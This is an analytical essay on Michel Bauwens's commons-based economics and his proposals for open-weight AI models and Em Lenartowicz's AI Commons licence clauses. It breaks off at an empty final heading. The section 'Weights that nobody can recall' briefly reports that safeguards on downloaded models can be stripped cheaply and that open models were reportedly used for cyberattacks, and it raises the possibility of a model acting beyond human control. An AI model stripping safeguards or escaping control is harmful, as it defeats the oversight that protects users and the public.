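# Michel Bauwens's proposals for commons-based and cooperative ownership of AI

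## Bauwens's programme for a commons economy before AI

Michel Bauwens is a Belgian theorist of the commons who co-founded the P2P (peer-to-peer) Foundation in 2006. The foundation studies how people produce things together without a boss or market prices directing them. According to Gerhardt (2020), a geographer who interviewed Bauwens for the journal *Antipode*, the foundation combines this theory with practical support for projects and policies. In 2014 Bauwens was research director of a project in Ecuador that planned a national economy around open knowledge, and he later co-wrote a commons plan for the Belgian city of Ghent. He now proposes that communities share open-weight AI models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) as tools. He has also joined a project by Em Lenartowicz to write licence terms that govern how organisations use AI.

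Both proposals grew out of an economic programme that he had worked out years before, mostly with the political economist Vasilis Kostakis.

### Commons and the licence paradox

In *Peer to Peer: The Commons Manifesto* (2019), Bauwens, Kostakis and Pazaitis follow the writer David Bollier in defining a commons as a shared resource that its users govern together by their own rules. The fields that medieval villagers managed jointly were a commons. Enclosure turns a commons into private property or a source of private rent. In Britain, enclosure meant fencing off the common pastures, and many of the farmers who had lived from them ended up selling their labour to factory owners.

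The legal scholar Yochai Benkler coined the term "commons-based peer production" for work like Wikipedia, where anyone may contribute to a common pool and anyone may use the result. Editors can reject contributions but cannot order anyone to write them. Bauwens told Gerhardt that peer production is only a "proto-mode" of production until contributors can make a living from it, a condition Benkler did not set. Most of Bauwens's programme is an attempt to meet that condition.

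In *From the Communism of Capital to Capital for the Commons*, a short paper in the journal *tripleC*, Bauwens and Kostakis (2014) trace the problem to licences. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, anyone may use and modify the code so long as the changes go back into the pool on the same terms. They call this communist in a technical sense, since people give what they can and take what they need. But multinationals can also take the code. Paradoxically, the more freely a community licenses its work, the more readily companies profit from it without owing its makers anything.

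The paper's main example is IBM's use of Linux, which is an awkward one because IBM contributes code and, as Bauwens mentions, helps to fund the Linux Foundation. The complaint is therefore about income. Most contributors to free software work unpaid, and those who earn money from it do so as employees of companies, on the companies' terms.

Cooperatives have roughly the opposite problem. Their worker-owners can earn a living from them, but they produce very little that outsiders can use. They patent and copyright their work like any other firm, and they are sometimes slow to admit new members who would share the profits.

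### Open cooperatives

Bauwens and Kostakis propose joining the two in what they call an open cooperative. Its statutes oblige it to create commons, so that a later board can't quietly drop the commitment when money is short. It also accounts for the costs its activity imposes on outsiders, and it gives users, investors and the surrounding community a say alongside workers.

Investors are hard to accommodate because they normally want control or an unlimited return. Bauwens and colleagues describe a solution from Enspiral, a network of professionals and small companies that began in Wellington, New Zealand. An Enspiral company can sell shares with an option that requires it to buy them back at an agreed price, which caps the investor's return. Once the company buys back every share, it can put all later profit into its social purpose.

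An open cooperative differs from the better-known platform cooperative, which is an online service that its workers or users own, such as a ride-hailing app that belongs to its drivers. Because that definition only covers ownership, drivers who keep their app's code secret still run a platform cooperative, but not an open one.

In Shareable's *Cooperativism in the Digital Era, or How to Form a Global Counter-Economy*, which they adapted from a 2016 book chapter, Bauwens and Kostakis argue that this matters a great deal because cooperatives tend to close themselves around a local or national membership, leaving the global market to large corporations. If drivers in one city build an app and keep it to themselves, drivers in the next city must pay to build another, while Uber spreads the cost of its software over many cities. A common pool of code would give small cooperatives some of that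 scale without a merger. The book also cites Rosa Luxemburg, who argued in 1899 that cooperatives in a capitalist market end up either behaving like their competitors or dissolving. It argues that platform cooperatives are prone to the same weakness as long as each stands alone.

### Copyfair, with an example

A copyfair licence is supposed to bring money from companies into the commons. Its model is the Peer Production License, which Dmytri Kleiner proposed in 2010.

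Take a community of farmers and engineers that publishes the design of a seed drill. A cooperative and a private company each build 1,000 drills and sell them at €500 apiece (the figures here are invented). What each of them owes depends on the licence:

- **A GPL-style licence.** Both may build and sell for free. They must share their improvements to the design, but the community receives no money.
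- **A Creative Commons non-commercial licence.** Neither may sell a single drill without separate permission. Bauwens and Kostakis dislike this option because it shuts the cooperative out along with the company.
- **A copyfair licence.** The cooperative sells its drills for free. The company must either contribute, say by paying an engineer to improve the design, or buy a licence. At a fee of 5% of sales it would owe €25,000, and the community could pay its designers with that.

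Kleiner's text is cruder than this. *Socialist Licenses* (Meretz, 2014) quotes its core clause, which allows commercial use only by worker-owned businesses that distribute all their gains among their worker-owners. Because the clause depends on ownership, a cooperative that has never contributed anything may use the work commercially, but a company that improves the drill every year may not. Bauwens and Kostakis instead describe an arrangement in which a multinational can carry on as before if it contributes. They endorse Kleiner's licence only as the first of its kind, "not in its full detail", and speak of "negotiated reciprocity" without saying how much contribution is enough or who decides.

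They also did not expect the fees to change much by themselves. They wrote that the main effect would be "ideological, or if you like, value-driven", in that cooperatives relying on the same pool would come to see themselves as one economy. The evidence in 2014 was slight. A translators' collective was trying out the licence, and Kostakis's research group had released a play that anyone could stage for free, except for profit-making productions, which had to negotiate. That arrangement had earned "a small capital".

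### Contributory accounting

Wages are a poor way to divide an open project's income, because contributors come and go and nobody has a job description. Under contributory accounting, members log their work, receive points for it, and share the income according to their points.

The standard example is Sensorica, a Montreal network that has designed open sensors since 2011. Separate companies sell the products, and the revenue goes back to everyone whose work the system has recorded, in proportion to their contribution. If a sensor brought in €10,000, and a designer had 50 points, a tester 30 and the manual's writer 20, they would receive €5,000, €3,000 and €2,000. Bauwens described this to Gerhardt as part of a "protective membrane". The money comes from a market that pays only for what sells, and the community then redistributes it by its own standard of what was useful.

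An hour of soldering and an hour of bookkeeping have no natural exchange rate, and Bauwens and his co-authors leave each community to set its own standard for comparing them. The log of contributions is also a weak point, since work that nobody records earns nothing. Kostakis and Bauwens, in *How to create a thriving global commons economy*, admit that Sensorica has had significant trouble documenting its work and that projects of this type can support only a small number of very dedicated people. The limit on how many people a project can support is a serious concession in a programme about livelihoods.

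### Karatani's four modes of exchange

How could a few small networks ever add up to a new economy? Bauwens's answer leans on the Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani, who divides history by the way people exchange things, where Marx had divided it by the way they produce them. Karatani distinguishes four modes:

- **Mode A, the gift.** A gift obliges the person who receives it to give something in return. Tribal societies ran mainly on this.
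- **Mode B, the state.** A ruler takes from subjects and offers protection and some redistribution.
- **Mode C, the market.** People exchange commodities for money. This mode dominates under capitalism.
- **Mode D, association.** The reciprocity of the gift returns at a higher level, beyond both state and capital, and individuals keep their freedom.

Every society mixes several modes of exchange, one of which dominates. Merchants traded in the free cities of medieval Europe for centuries before the market became dominant. Bauwens and colleagues conclude that political revolutions complete a shift in social power rather than start it. In their view, a commons economy can emerge only once there are commoners, just as capitalism emerged only after there were capitalists.

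Karatani is more cautious than Bauwens about Mode D. He treats it as a "regulative idea", an aim that can guide action but exists nowhere, while Bauwens sees its beginnings in Linux and Wikipedia. In *Placing the Commons in a Temporal Framework*, Bauwens and Ramos follow the anthropologist Alan Page Fiske in splitting Mode A into the gift, which creates a debt between two parties, and an older practice of pooling, in which each person gives to the group and draws from it. The split helps Bauwens's case because Wikipedia looks much more like pooling than gift-giving. Bauwens and Ramos report that Karatani agreed in private correspondence that his "new associationism" comes close to pooling.

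### The transition strategy

The *Commons Manifesto* turns this reading of history into a plan. Commoners should first pool whatever they can. Knowledge, code and designs can go to everyone without conditions, because one person's use leaves nothing less for the next. Materials and labour do run out, so there the authors want reciprocity, with open cooperatives and copyfair licences to enforce it. (This sits uneasily with copyfair itself, which puts a condition on designs. Their way round it is that anyone may share the knowledge freely and only its commercial use carries a price.)

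They also want a "partner state", which would keep the protections of the welfare state and also supply the infrastructure citizens need to create things themselves. Their clearest model is Bologna's 2014 regulation. Residents propose to look after a square or an empty building, and the city signs a pact specifying the help it will give. Bologna had registered 280 pacts by the time of the book, and more than 140 other Italian cities had followed its example.

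A plan like this needs a friendly government. Bauwens told Gerhardt that the faction that had invited his team to Ecuador lost its influence while the team was still working there, and that a faction in favour of resource extraction won. He also cited a comparison of 1,000 urban commons projects, half of them in the Global South. Local governments helped many of the northern projects, but the southern ones were mostly on their own, and local elites ignored or opposed them.

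Finally, the book proposes that commoners organise locally through Chambers of the Commons for enterprises and Assemblies of the Commons for citizens. Global associations of commons-based businesses, and coalitions of Green, Pirate and new left parties, would operate above the local level. The case for the global layer draws on Karatani, who argues that capitalism lasts because the nation pushes the state to restrain markets when they do too much damage. Bauwens thinks this correction has stopped working because capital, unlike voters, moves across borders.

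Production in such an economy would follow cosmo-localism, in which whatever is light, such as knowledge and designs, circulates worldwide, and whatever is heavy stays as local as possible. The French group L'Atelier Paysan, for example, shares designs for small farm machines that a workshop anywhere can build and adapt. Its proponents argue that the present economy does the opposite, treating finite materials as endless and using patents to make knowledge scarce.

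They predict less transport and longer-lasting products, since a community that designs a machine for its own use has no reason to make it wear out. The book concedes that its claims about sustainability rest on "thin empirical foundations", and Kostakis and Bauwens note that even the local manufacturers depend heavily on cheap, mass-produced parts.

### Can cooperatives outgrow the market?

Stefan Meretz, a software engineer and commons theorist, thinks the strategy rests on a mistake about what cooperatives are. A cooperative sells in a market, so it must reinvest its surplus to match its competitors' costs, whatever its members would prefer. In his view, copyfair doesn't relieve this pressure, because if cooperative A shares its design with cooperative B, B can use it to drive A out of business. Meretz concludes that the programme changes who receives the profit but leaves production for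 profit intact, and that nobody can beat capitalism "on its own terrain". He prefers the GPL, under which companies may use the software but can never turn it into a commodity. Rigi (2014), in *The Coming Revolution of Peer Production and Revolutionary Cooperatives*, agrees that such cooperatives would become part of the capitalist economy, and calls the Peer Production License a rent-seeking instrument.

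Bauwens grants much of this. In the 2014 paper, he and Kostakis already say that cooperatives often over-adapt to capitalism, which is why they want the duty to the commons written into cooperatives' constitutions. In the 2019 interview, he argued that no movement anywhere has the power to change who controls land and capital, so the choice is between building inside the present system and waiting. The membrane of accounting rules and licences should protect what people build in the meantime. He left open how the commons would then become dominant, saying that the foundation had not "thought through this ulterior revolutionary phase yet".

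This is a reasonable case for starting now but an incomplete answer to Meretz. Accounting rules change how a cooperative divides its income, but not the price at which it has to sell. To address the price, Bauwens needs his other claim, that cooperatives with pooled knowledge would have an "extraordinary competitive edge". But companies that draw on the same pool get the same edge, as he and his co-authors say of IBM, unless a licence makes them pay for it. So copyfair has to work as an economic barrier, though he and Kostakis expected it to be mainly a statement of values.

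## 2025: open-weight models as tools for commons communities

Companies train AI models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it work that other people published for free. To a theorist of the commons, this looks like enclosure. The P2P Foundation's wiki page *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a May 2023 article in which the journalist Naomi Klein calls the models "enclosure and appropriation machines". She also expected the companies to follow the familiar plan of giving the product away until people depended on it and competitors had failed, then bringing in advertising and rising subscription fees.

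Bauwens wrote nothing on that page, but he gave his own view at the time in a French interview, Bauwens and Chaix (2024), *Bifurquer d’un système de valeurs marchandes vers un système de valeurs contributives*. Victor Chaix, a researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained its models on works under Creative Commons licences, and asked whether a commons has to be open to everyone. Bauwens replied with his licence paradox and with copyfair, which would create what he called "limited commons". He also wanted institutions that could defend the commons worldwide against large companies.

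Bauwens didn't say how any of this would apply to training a model. A copyfair licence binds only companies that need permission to use the work, and AI companies have argued in court that they don't need permission for training.

### The essay of February 2025

Thirteen months later, Bauwens wrote about AI as something commoners could use. He was responding to DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download. In *AI and the Advent of the Age of the Brahmin Workers*, Bauwens (2025) called it a historical pivot to "Peer to Peer AI". Much of this short essay concerns Hindu, Christian and Russian philosophies of history, and it doesn't return to the question of whose work the models were trained on.

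The argument starts from a passage by the writer Venkatesh Rao, who divides society into monarchs, oligarchs, technocrats and workers. Rao thinks AI favours the workers because it gives them centuries of knowledge that technocrats had kept to themselves. He compares AI to the longbow. According to a passage on the P2P Foundation wiki, an English law of 1252 required yeomen to become proficient with the longbow, an acknowledgement that ordinary people's skills mattered. Rao wrote that he could already, at a stretch, buy the hardware to run a state-of-the-art model at home, and that basically anyone could within ten years.

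Bauwens agrees, and adds a history of knowledge. Guilds kept technical knowledge secret until Enlightenment humanists opened it up, he says, and merchants then gained more from it than the public did because they owned the machines that could put it to use. He doesn't apply this warning to AI, but the owners of computer chips could easily benefit in the same way now.

Many of the technically minded people Bauwens talked to had been convinced that a single company would build a superintelligent AI, use it to dominate the world and end democracy. He thought DeepSeek showed that this was no longer certain, since a company outside the American elite had matched the leaders and given its model away.

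He concludes from this that the communities he has long supported, which share designs worldwide and produce locally, are "in a position to have their own AI tools". He gives no example, but a network of workshops that builds farm machines could download a model, train it further on its own manuals and repair records, and share the adapted version with workshops in other countries. No AI company could read the workshops' questions or raise the price of using the model.

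### Crypto, Brahmin workers and natural limits

Such communities need money, and Bauwens looks to cryptocurrency networks for it. He argues that they offer a way to coordinate work and pay for commons without a state or a corporation. In the Bauwens and Chaix interview, he says that about a quarter of contributors to ordinary open-source projects go unpaid and that large companies pay most of the rest. A crypto network issues its own tokens and can reserve some of them to pay for work.

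He also likes the voting rules that some of these networks use to limit the power of wealth. Under quadratic voting, the price of votes rises with the square of their number, so one rich member who spends 100 tokens gets 10 votes, while 100 members who spend one token each get 100 votes in total. The rule fails if the rich member can pose as 100 people. Bauwens never explains how a network would use tokens to pay for AI.

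People who work in crypto are mostly programmers. Bauwens calls them "Brahmin workers" because they own their computers but not the systems that decide what their work is worth. The term comes from a Hindu account of history in which priests (Brahmins), warriors, merchants and workers rule in turn, each age worse than the one before. The futurist Lawrence Taub had reinterpreted this cycle of decline as progress, with the rise of the workers as an advance. Bauwens goes further and hopes for a new group that combines the priests' knowledge with the workers' productive labour. AI could help by bringing the programmers' kind of knowledge to all other workers.

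Finally, Bauwens wants a path between those who would cut the use of energy and materials and those who trust technology to overcome natural limits. He thinks people could keep a modern way of life while using less if they shared more, but that managing so many shared resources would be complicated enough to require AI.

This is the least developed part of the essay, since he doesn't say what the AI would calculate or who would act on the result. An earlier report of his, *P2P Accounting for Planetary Survival*, looks at shared accounts that would help producers stay within planetary limits, and AI could plausibly help keep those accounts. But in an article on the foundation's own wiki, Klein objects that governments have known for decades what to do about the climate and have held back because action would strand trillions of dollars in fossil-fuel assets. She adds that the servers behind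 AI are a growing source of emissions, which Bauwens doesn't mention.

Bauwens says he isn't predicting utopia. After 1993 the web gave billions of people a way to publish and connect, but after 2000 companies took back much of the control by routing that activity through their own servers. He presents open AI as a new "weapon" in a fight that either side could win.

### What DeepSeek released

Bauwens describes DeepSeek's model as "fully open source", much cheaper than an OpenAI subscription, and made with 90% fewer chips, but only the price claim is accurate as written.

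According to Truthdig's *Toward a People's AI*, DeepSeek published R1's weights (its trained parameters) and architecture, but not its training data or code. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition also requires the code and information about the data. Without them, people can run and adapt a model but can't check what it learned from or rebuild it from scratch. R1 was therefore open-weight rather than open source, though Truthdig says DeepSeek disclosed more than Meta did for its comparable Llama models.

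Bauwens gives no source for the chip figure, but it fits a comparison with Meta. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. Meta had reported about 30.8 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so DeepSeek used 91% less computing time. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run would cost $5.6 million, which many newspapers reported as the cost of the model. That sum leaves out earlier research and experiments, and Truthdig calls it plausible that the company had spent more than $500 million over its history.

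These savings are on training, which a workshop or a cooperative wouldn't do from scratch. It has to pay to run the model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, whereas an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions that fit on a laptop, but they are less capable. A group that wanted to run the full model in 2025 needed an expensive server. A federation of cooperatives might reasonably have bought one together, but the essay doesn't discuss hardware beyond Rao's prediction that it would get cheaper.

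Bauwens also quotes the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who thanked DeepSeek for treating AI as a shared human endeavour. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described more commercial aims. He wanted to build a "moat" against competitors by hiring the best people, and he wanted an industry that directly used DeepSeek's technology. The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour open release. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, reports that Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its vision of global governance. These motives don't make the weights less useful, but commons communities depend on company and government strategies for their supply.

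### Anadiotis's reply

George Anadiotis, a friend of Bauwens who teaches courses on using AI, answered the essay in *Peer to Peer AI*. He was sympathetic but unsure that a new era had begun. He noted that DeepSeek's model was not the first or only open model to rival those of the large companies, and that it had mainly caught the public's attention, as ChatGPT had before it.

He then asked what "peer to peer" meant here. A small team working for one employer made DeepSeek's model. Companies make nearly all models this way because the work needs scarce expertise and close coordination. The closest to a peer-produced model was BLOOM, developed by more than 1,000 researchers from many countries in the BigScience project. By 2025 BLOOM was three years old, and Anadiotis saw no sign that anyone was maintaining it or preparing a successor. Peers could therefore use AI but weren't producing it,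 which is a large gap for Bauwens because his programme is about production.

Anadiotis also doubted that crypto would bring programmers and other workers together. He counted himself among the "worker-technocrats" and thought their culture, income and technical background set them too far apart from everyone else.

Bauwens was more hopeful about avoiding recapture than the history of the web might suggest. People stay on Facebook because other people are there, but someone who asks a model a question gains nothing from its other users and may get a slower answer because of them. He acknowledged that this might change once AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, begin to interact with one another. Companies now use such agents widely, so this exception matters more than it did when he wrote.

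The companies do gain from each new user in another way, because questions and feedback help them improve their models. This applies to DeepSeek's online service as much as to OpenAI's. Only people who run a model themselves can keep their data to themselves, and Anadiotis warned that running one takes suitable hardware, considerable expertise and well-organised data. He expected the know-how to spread gradually from organisations to individual enthusiasts and then more widely, but added that "access does not necessarily mean productive use".

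That last remark is easy to forget in Rao's version of the argument. A longbow was useless to a yeoman who hadn't practised, so the law required him to practise.

### Is a downloadable model a commons?

Bauwens uses a definition of a commons that requires its users to govern it. People who download DeepSeek's R1 can do as they like with their copy, but they have no say over what DeepSeek trains its next model on, what that model refuses to do, or whether the company releases it. Linux users who dislike the project's direction have everything they need to continue it on their own. But users of an open-weight model can only adapt the last version they received, because they don't have what they need to retrain it from scratch.

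In the Bauwens and Chaix interview, Bauwens complained of "false commons", platforms that let people share things and then charge them for it. An open-weight model is better because its maker can't charge for a copy already on someone else's server. It is closer to a gift from a company to the public. A community can build a commons around the model by pooling its own data, adapting the model and deciding together how to use it. The commons would then be the adapted model and the rules for it, and the community would still rely on the company for anything newer.

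The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that some Chinese companies' new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. These licences are structured rather like copyfair, except that the money goes to the developer and not to the people whose writing trained the model.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

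Bauwens was right that no single company would control AI. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by some months. They have many users, but few are the ones he had in mind. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, among the American companies that have adopted Chinese open-weight models.

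IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company's assistant. Another version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

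This is good evidence that an organisation can run capable AI without depending on an AI company from day to day. It also looks a lot like what happened with Linux, where corporations with engineers and servers were best placed to profit from free code. A drivers' cooperative could download the same models as DoorDash, but so far that hasn't given it an advantage.

Even DoorDash can't always switch models quickly. It estimated that replacing one it had built into a larger system could take six months.

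Communities can't be sure of getting new open-weight models, because the supply depends partly on Chinese government policy. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so communities can keep the models they have, and it doesn't cover access to models over the internet. However, it would ban exporting core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

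The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models as an alternative to Chinese ones and publicise the risks of the Chinese models. If it works, communities will have a second source of open models, again because of national rivalry.

Rao's prediction depends on running costs continuing to fall. For example, if the cost of a given capability fell 13-fold a year, a task that costs a cooperative €1,000 a month today would cost about €77 a month after one year and €6 a month after two. Rao expected the savings to come from hardware, but newer models also reduce costs because they can often do the same work with less computing.

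The most capable AI systems are becoming more centralised. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog *Windows on Theory*, contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and spread out, with AI systems, which are growing and moving into ever larger data centres. Open-weight models can keep improving while this happens. Local communities would then get steadily better and cheaper tools, but whoever owns the data centres would stay ahead. The lag hardly matters for drafting a manual or translating a design, but it does matter to a cooperative whose competitor can afford the newest model.

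### Weights that nobody can recall

In his essay, Bauwens warns about concentrated power. He doesn't discuss the misuse of open models or the possibility that a model might escape human control, which are the main reasons others oppose releasing the weights of very capable systems.

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for abuse, block users, or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, as it could if it offered the model only through its own service. No one could switch off every copy if the model began to act against its users' intentions. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that anyone can download a model once, rename it, and build it into other products, and that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

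The joint report's examples come from cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. In South Korea that autumn, an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen of the two committees behind the report, both Republicans, also have grievances against China, and much of the report concerns dependence on a rival. But the problem with safeguards would be the same if the weights came from the United States.

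Defenders of openness can point to June of the same year, when, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking capabilities. The department later removed the controls. Foreign users of a closed model can lose access through a decision they have no part in, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly and small organisations test their own defences without asking a large company for access. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen, who are critics of these models, accept that companies may choose them for their capability, low cost and room for customisation.

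Much of this dispute depends on how capable the model is. A network that designs farm machines doesn't need an AI that can break into banks, so Bauwens's argument could still hold under a rule that kept the most dangerous weights private. Such a rule would be hard to write, because the same general programming skill serves both purposes, and five months is little time to prepare defences. The rule would also give someone the power to decide which models the public may have. Bauwens worries about that kind of power but doesn't say who should hold it.

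## 2026: licence terms to govern how AI is used

In *Three Speculative Futurists*, Bauwens (2026) compares Rao with Alan Kazlev, who divides the history of civilisation into stages, and Chor Pharn, a futurist in Singapore who writes about an emerging "machine civilisation". He quotes the passage by Rao that had so impressed him the year before, in which workers gain the technocrats' knowledge through AI, but this time he raises an objection.

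Rao expects power to keep spreading outwards and downwards. He thinks that since about 2000 the world order has been a "divergence machine", which produces variety instead of imposing one standard on everybody. Bauwens finds this close to his own hope that commoners can build a new economy in the gaps of the old one. But he thinks Rao, and perhaps Chor Pharn too, overlooks a conflict between the forces of extraction and the forces of regeneration. The forces of extraction are the people who put AI online to gain more control over surplus value (in Marx's sense, what workers produce beyond what they are paid). AI, he writes, has introduced "a new mode of Extraction, with a new class of techno-oligarchs". He identifies the forces of regeneration with Karatani's Mode D.

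This differs markedly from the essay on DeepSeek, but the passage is only a few sentences long. Bauwens names no company and doesn't say how the extraction works. He could mean that AI companies use people's writing without paying for it, that they charge rent for access to models, or that employers keep the wages they save through automation. These problems would need different remedies, since paying writers would not help a programmer who lost her job to automation.

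Kazlev comes closer to offering a test, because he classifies a society by what it uses AI for. In his scheme, a society with advanced AI still belongs to the extractive industrial stage if it uses AI only to compete or to exploit resources.

### Bauwens on what AI is for

In March 2026 Bauwens recorded Orchestrate all the Things' half-hour podcast *AI Without the Magic* with Anadiotis, who had answered his DeepSeek essay. They discussed what AI is and isn't, the damage that hype does, and how to use AI tools without giving up one's judgement. Bauwens uses such tools himself, and *Three Speculative Futurists* links to what he calls a modest "AI-enhanced framing exercise" on universalism.

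Bauwens gives his fullest account of AI's purpose in *The historical evolution of translocal civilizational infrastructures*, a long essay on networks that cross borders, such as guilds, diasporas and monastic orders. He argues that AI matters mainly as a means of synthesis, and much less as a replacement for labour or as an agent in its own right. Researchers and institutions now produce more knowledge than any of them can take in, and AI can assemble it into something people can use. It can also turn measurements of soil, watersheds, biodiversity and energy flows into terms a community can discuss. Bauwens adds that AI would not speak for nature or replace human judgement.

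This adds some detail to his 2025 account, which said only that sharing resources on a large scale would require AI. A village could ask a model how three dry summers have affected its groundwater, and use the answer to decide how much each farm may pump. But somebody has to choose which measurements go into the model, and a farmer with a deep well has an interest in which ones are used. Bauwens wants new institutions, "Magisteria of the Commons", to look after shared ecosystems and knowledge across borders. He calls them speculative, and he doesn't say whether they would own the AI or who would check its answers.

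The most detailed answer on Bauwens's Substack to the question of control is by someone else. It is the second article in a series he calls "Civilizational AI". He doesn't name the first one there, but it may be the article on the "pragmatic role of AI" that accompanied the podcast, though nothing in the podcast's notes places it in the series.

### Lenartowicz's proposal

Em Lenartowicz, a social scientist who led the project at the Center Leo Apostel for Interdisciplinary Studies (CLEA), part of the Free University of Brussels (VUB), proposed the AI Commons licence. Bauwens published her guest editorial and introduced it as important. He disclosed that they are colleagues at CLEA, where he is a guest researcher, and in a fellowship of the NuNet Foundation. CLEA researchers founded NuNet to build a worldwide market in decentralised computing. Bauwens said the article wasn't directly related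 to that work, although one of the article's four examples is a decentralised computing network. He and Kostakis both sat on the project's working group. Kostakis and Aristotle Tympas had argued for community-controlled AI in 2025.

Lenartowicz, in *The AI Commons Licence*, begins with an AI that tracks a person's body so well that they hardly ever need a doctor. She argues that nobody can judge whether this is good or bad without knowing the terms on which it is offered. With the same software, a health service could treat everyone and keep their records private, or an insurer could raise premiums for the people it expects to fall ill. These choices are written into terms of service, procurement clauses and cloud contracts, which most people regard as paperwork. She calls each such arrangement a deployment.

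Her second reason concerns scale. CLEA's *AI Commons Commitments (AICC), a licence framework for AI deployments*, the project's own record, explains it most fully. The effects that matter most to society, such as the concentration of gains, come from a very large number of deployments together. If a thousand firms each stop hiring three junior programmers, no single contract looks alarming, but 3,000 graduates are looking for work. Even if regulators make each system lawful and engineers make it reliable, the combined effect may still be harmful. Lenartowicz therefore wants to change the rules that the parties to each deal follow.

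The argument fits what has happened to open-weight models. DoorDash got its Chinese models without paying, but a free licence for the weights gives its couriers no say in how the company uses the models.

### Six sets of clauses

Lenartowicz proposes standard clauses that organisations can insert into the contracts they already use. There are six sets:

- **Value.** A fixed share of the gains from automation goes to the people who create the value, keep the system going or bear its costs.
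- **Transparency.** The operator keeps publishing test results, a log of changes and reports of serious incidents for as long as the system runs.
- **Sustainability.** The parties account for energy and emissions by a common method, and the requirements tighten as use grows.
- **Access.** Public-interest users get reserved capacity or predictable prices, and customers can leave and take what is theirs with them.
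- **Reciprocity.** A company that makes money from shared resources pays into a fund for maintaining them.
- **Governance.** People whom the system affects can demand a review, and a named body can pause it or impose conditions.

An organisation may adopt one set or all six. The obligations can still apply when another company resells the system or builds it into a product, and the adopter can also make them a condition for its suppliers.

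Her example is a social network that uses AI to find harassment and disinformation. Under the transparency clauses, it must publish how many posts the system flags and how often moderators reverse a decision on appeal. It can't explain a model it licenses from someone else, so it buys only from vendors who supply their own test results. A vendor who prepares these results for one large customer can offer them to others.

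### An automation contract and a residents' board

The value clauses are the most ambitious. In Lenartowicz's example, a consultancy wins a contract to automate much of the software work at a European infrastructure company. Work that used to take several hundred person-years now needs only a small team with AI tools. The contract sets a baseline from past costs and sends a fixed share of the documented savings to a fund for affected staff at both companies. Staff representatives help run the fund.

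She gives no amounts, so these figures are invented. Suppose the work used to cost €10 million a year and now costs €4 million. The saving is €6 million, and at a fixed 20% the fund receives €1.2 million. The two companies divide the remaining €4.8 million through the price they agree. If the saving came from cutting 60 jobs that cost €100,000 each, the fund would have €20,000 for each person, which is enough for retraining but much less than a salary.

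The amount the fund receives depends on the baseline. The infrastructure company might argue that ordinary improvements would have brought the cost down to €8 million anyway. The saving would then be €4 million and the fund would get €800,000. The two companies that sign the contract both gain from a low baseline. Lenartowicz gives staff a place on the body that spends the money, but the example doesn't give them one in the negotiation that sets the amount.

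Her example for the governance clauses is a company that sells AI cameras to housing associations. The cameras spot break-ins and fires, but they can also recognise faces and track people from one entrance to another. Under ordinary terms, the association and the vendor choose the settings, and residents may find out about them only when something goes wrong.

Her contract clauses require a residents' board and list the decisions that need its consent: whether to allow facial recognition, whether to share footage with the police, how long to keep footage, which areas to film, and what counts as a security incident. The vendor may change these settings only after the board has recorded a decision. After a serious incident, the board can call in an outside reviewer and have particular features temporarily switched off.

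This comes closer to a commons than a downloadable model does, because the people affected by the system help to govern it. They don't own it, though, and the housing association could presumably let the contract expire and sign an ordinary one.

### Copyleft, copyfair and contract

Lenartowicz takes inspiration from Creative Commons and open-source licences, especially copyleft licences such as the GPL. Copyleft relies on copyright, so a company that distributes GPL code and ignores the conditions infringes the author's copyright, even if it has never dealt with the author. Lenartowicz's clauses, by contrast, bind only those who agree to them. If a reseller leaves them out of its contract with the next customer, that customer is not bound by them, and the only recourse is against the reseller.

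Relying on contract also has the advantage of covering AI that runs as a service on someone else's computers, which is how most people use it. The GPL's duty to share applies only to those who distribute copies, so a company that runs modified code on its own servers can keep its changes private. But people who use an AI service have to accept its terms, which can contain whatever the parties agree. The clauses also don't depend on the unsettled question of whether AI companies need permission to train on published work.

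Lenartowicz places her reciprocity clauses in the "copyfair neighbourhood", but unlike copyfair, they give cooperatives no better terms than other companies. None of the six sets requires an AI system to be owned cooperatively, and the companies in her automation example remain ordinary companies throughout. Meretz's complaint that copyfair leaves production for profit intact applies more strongly to Lenartowicz's scheme. Her scheme is much less of a programme for a new economy than Bauwens's, but a city or a company could start using it without waiting for a new economy.

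### Would anyone sign?

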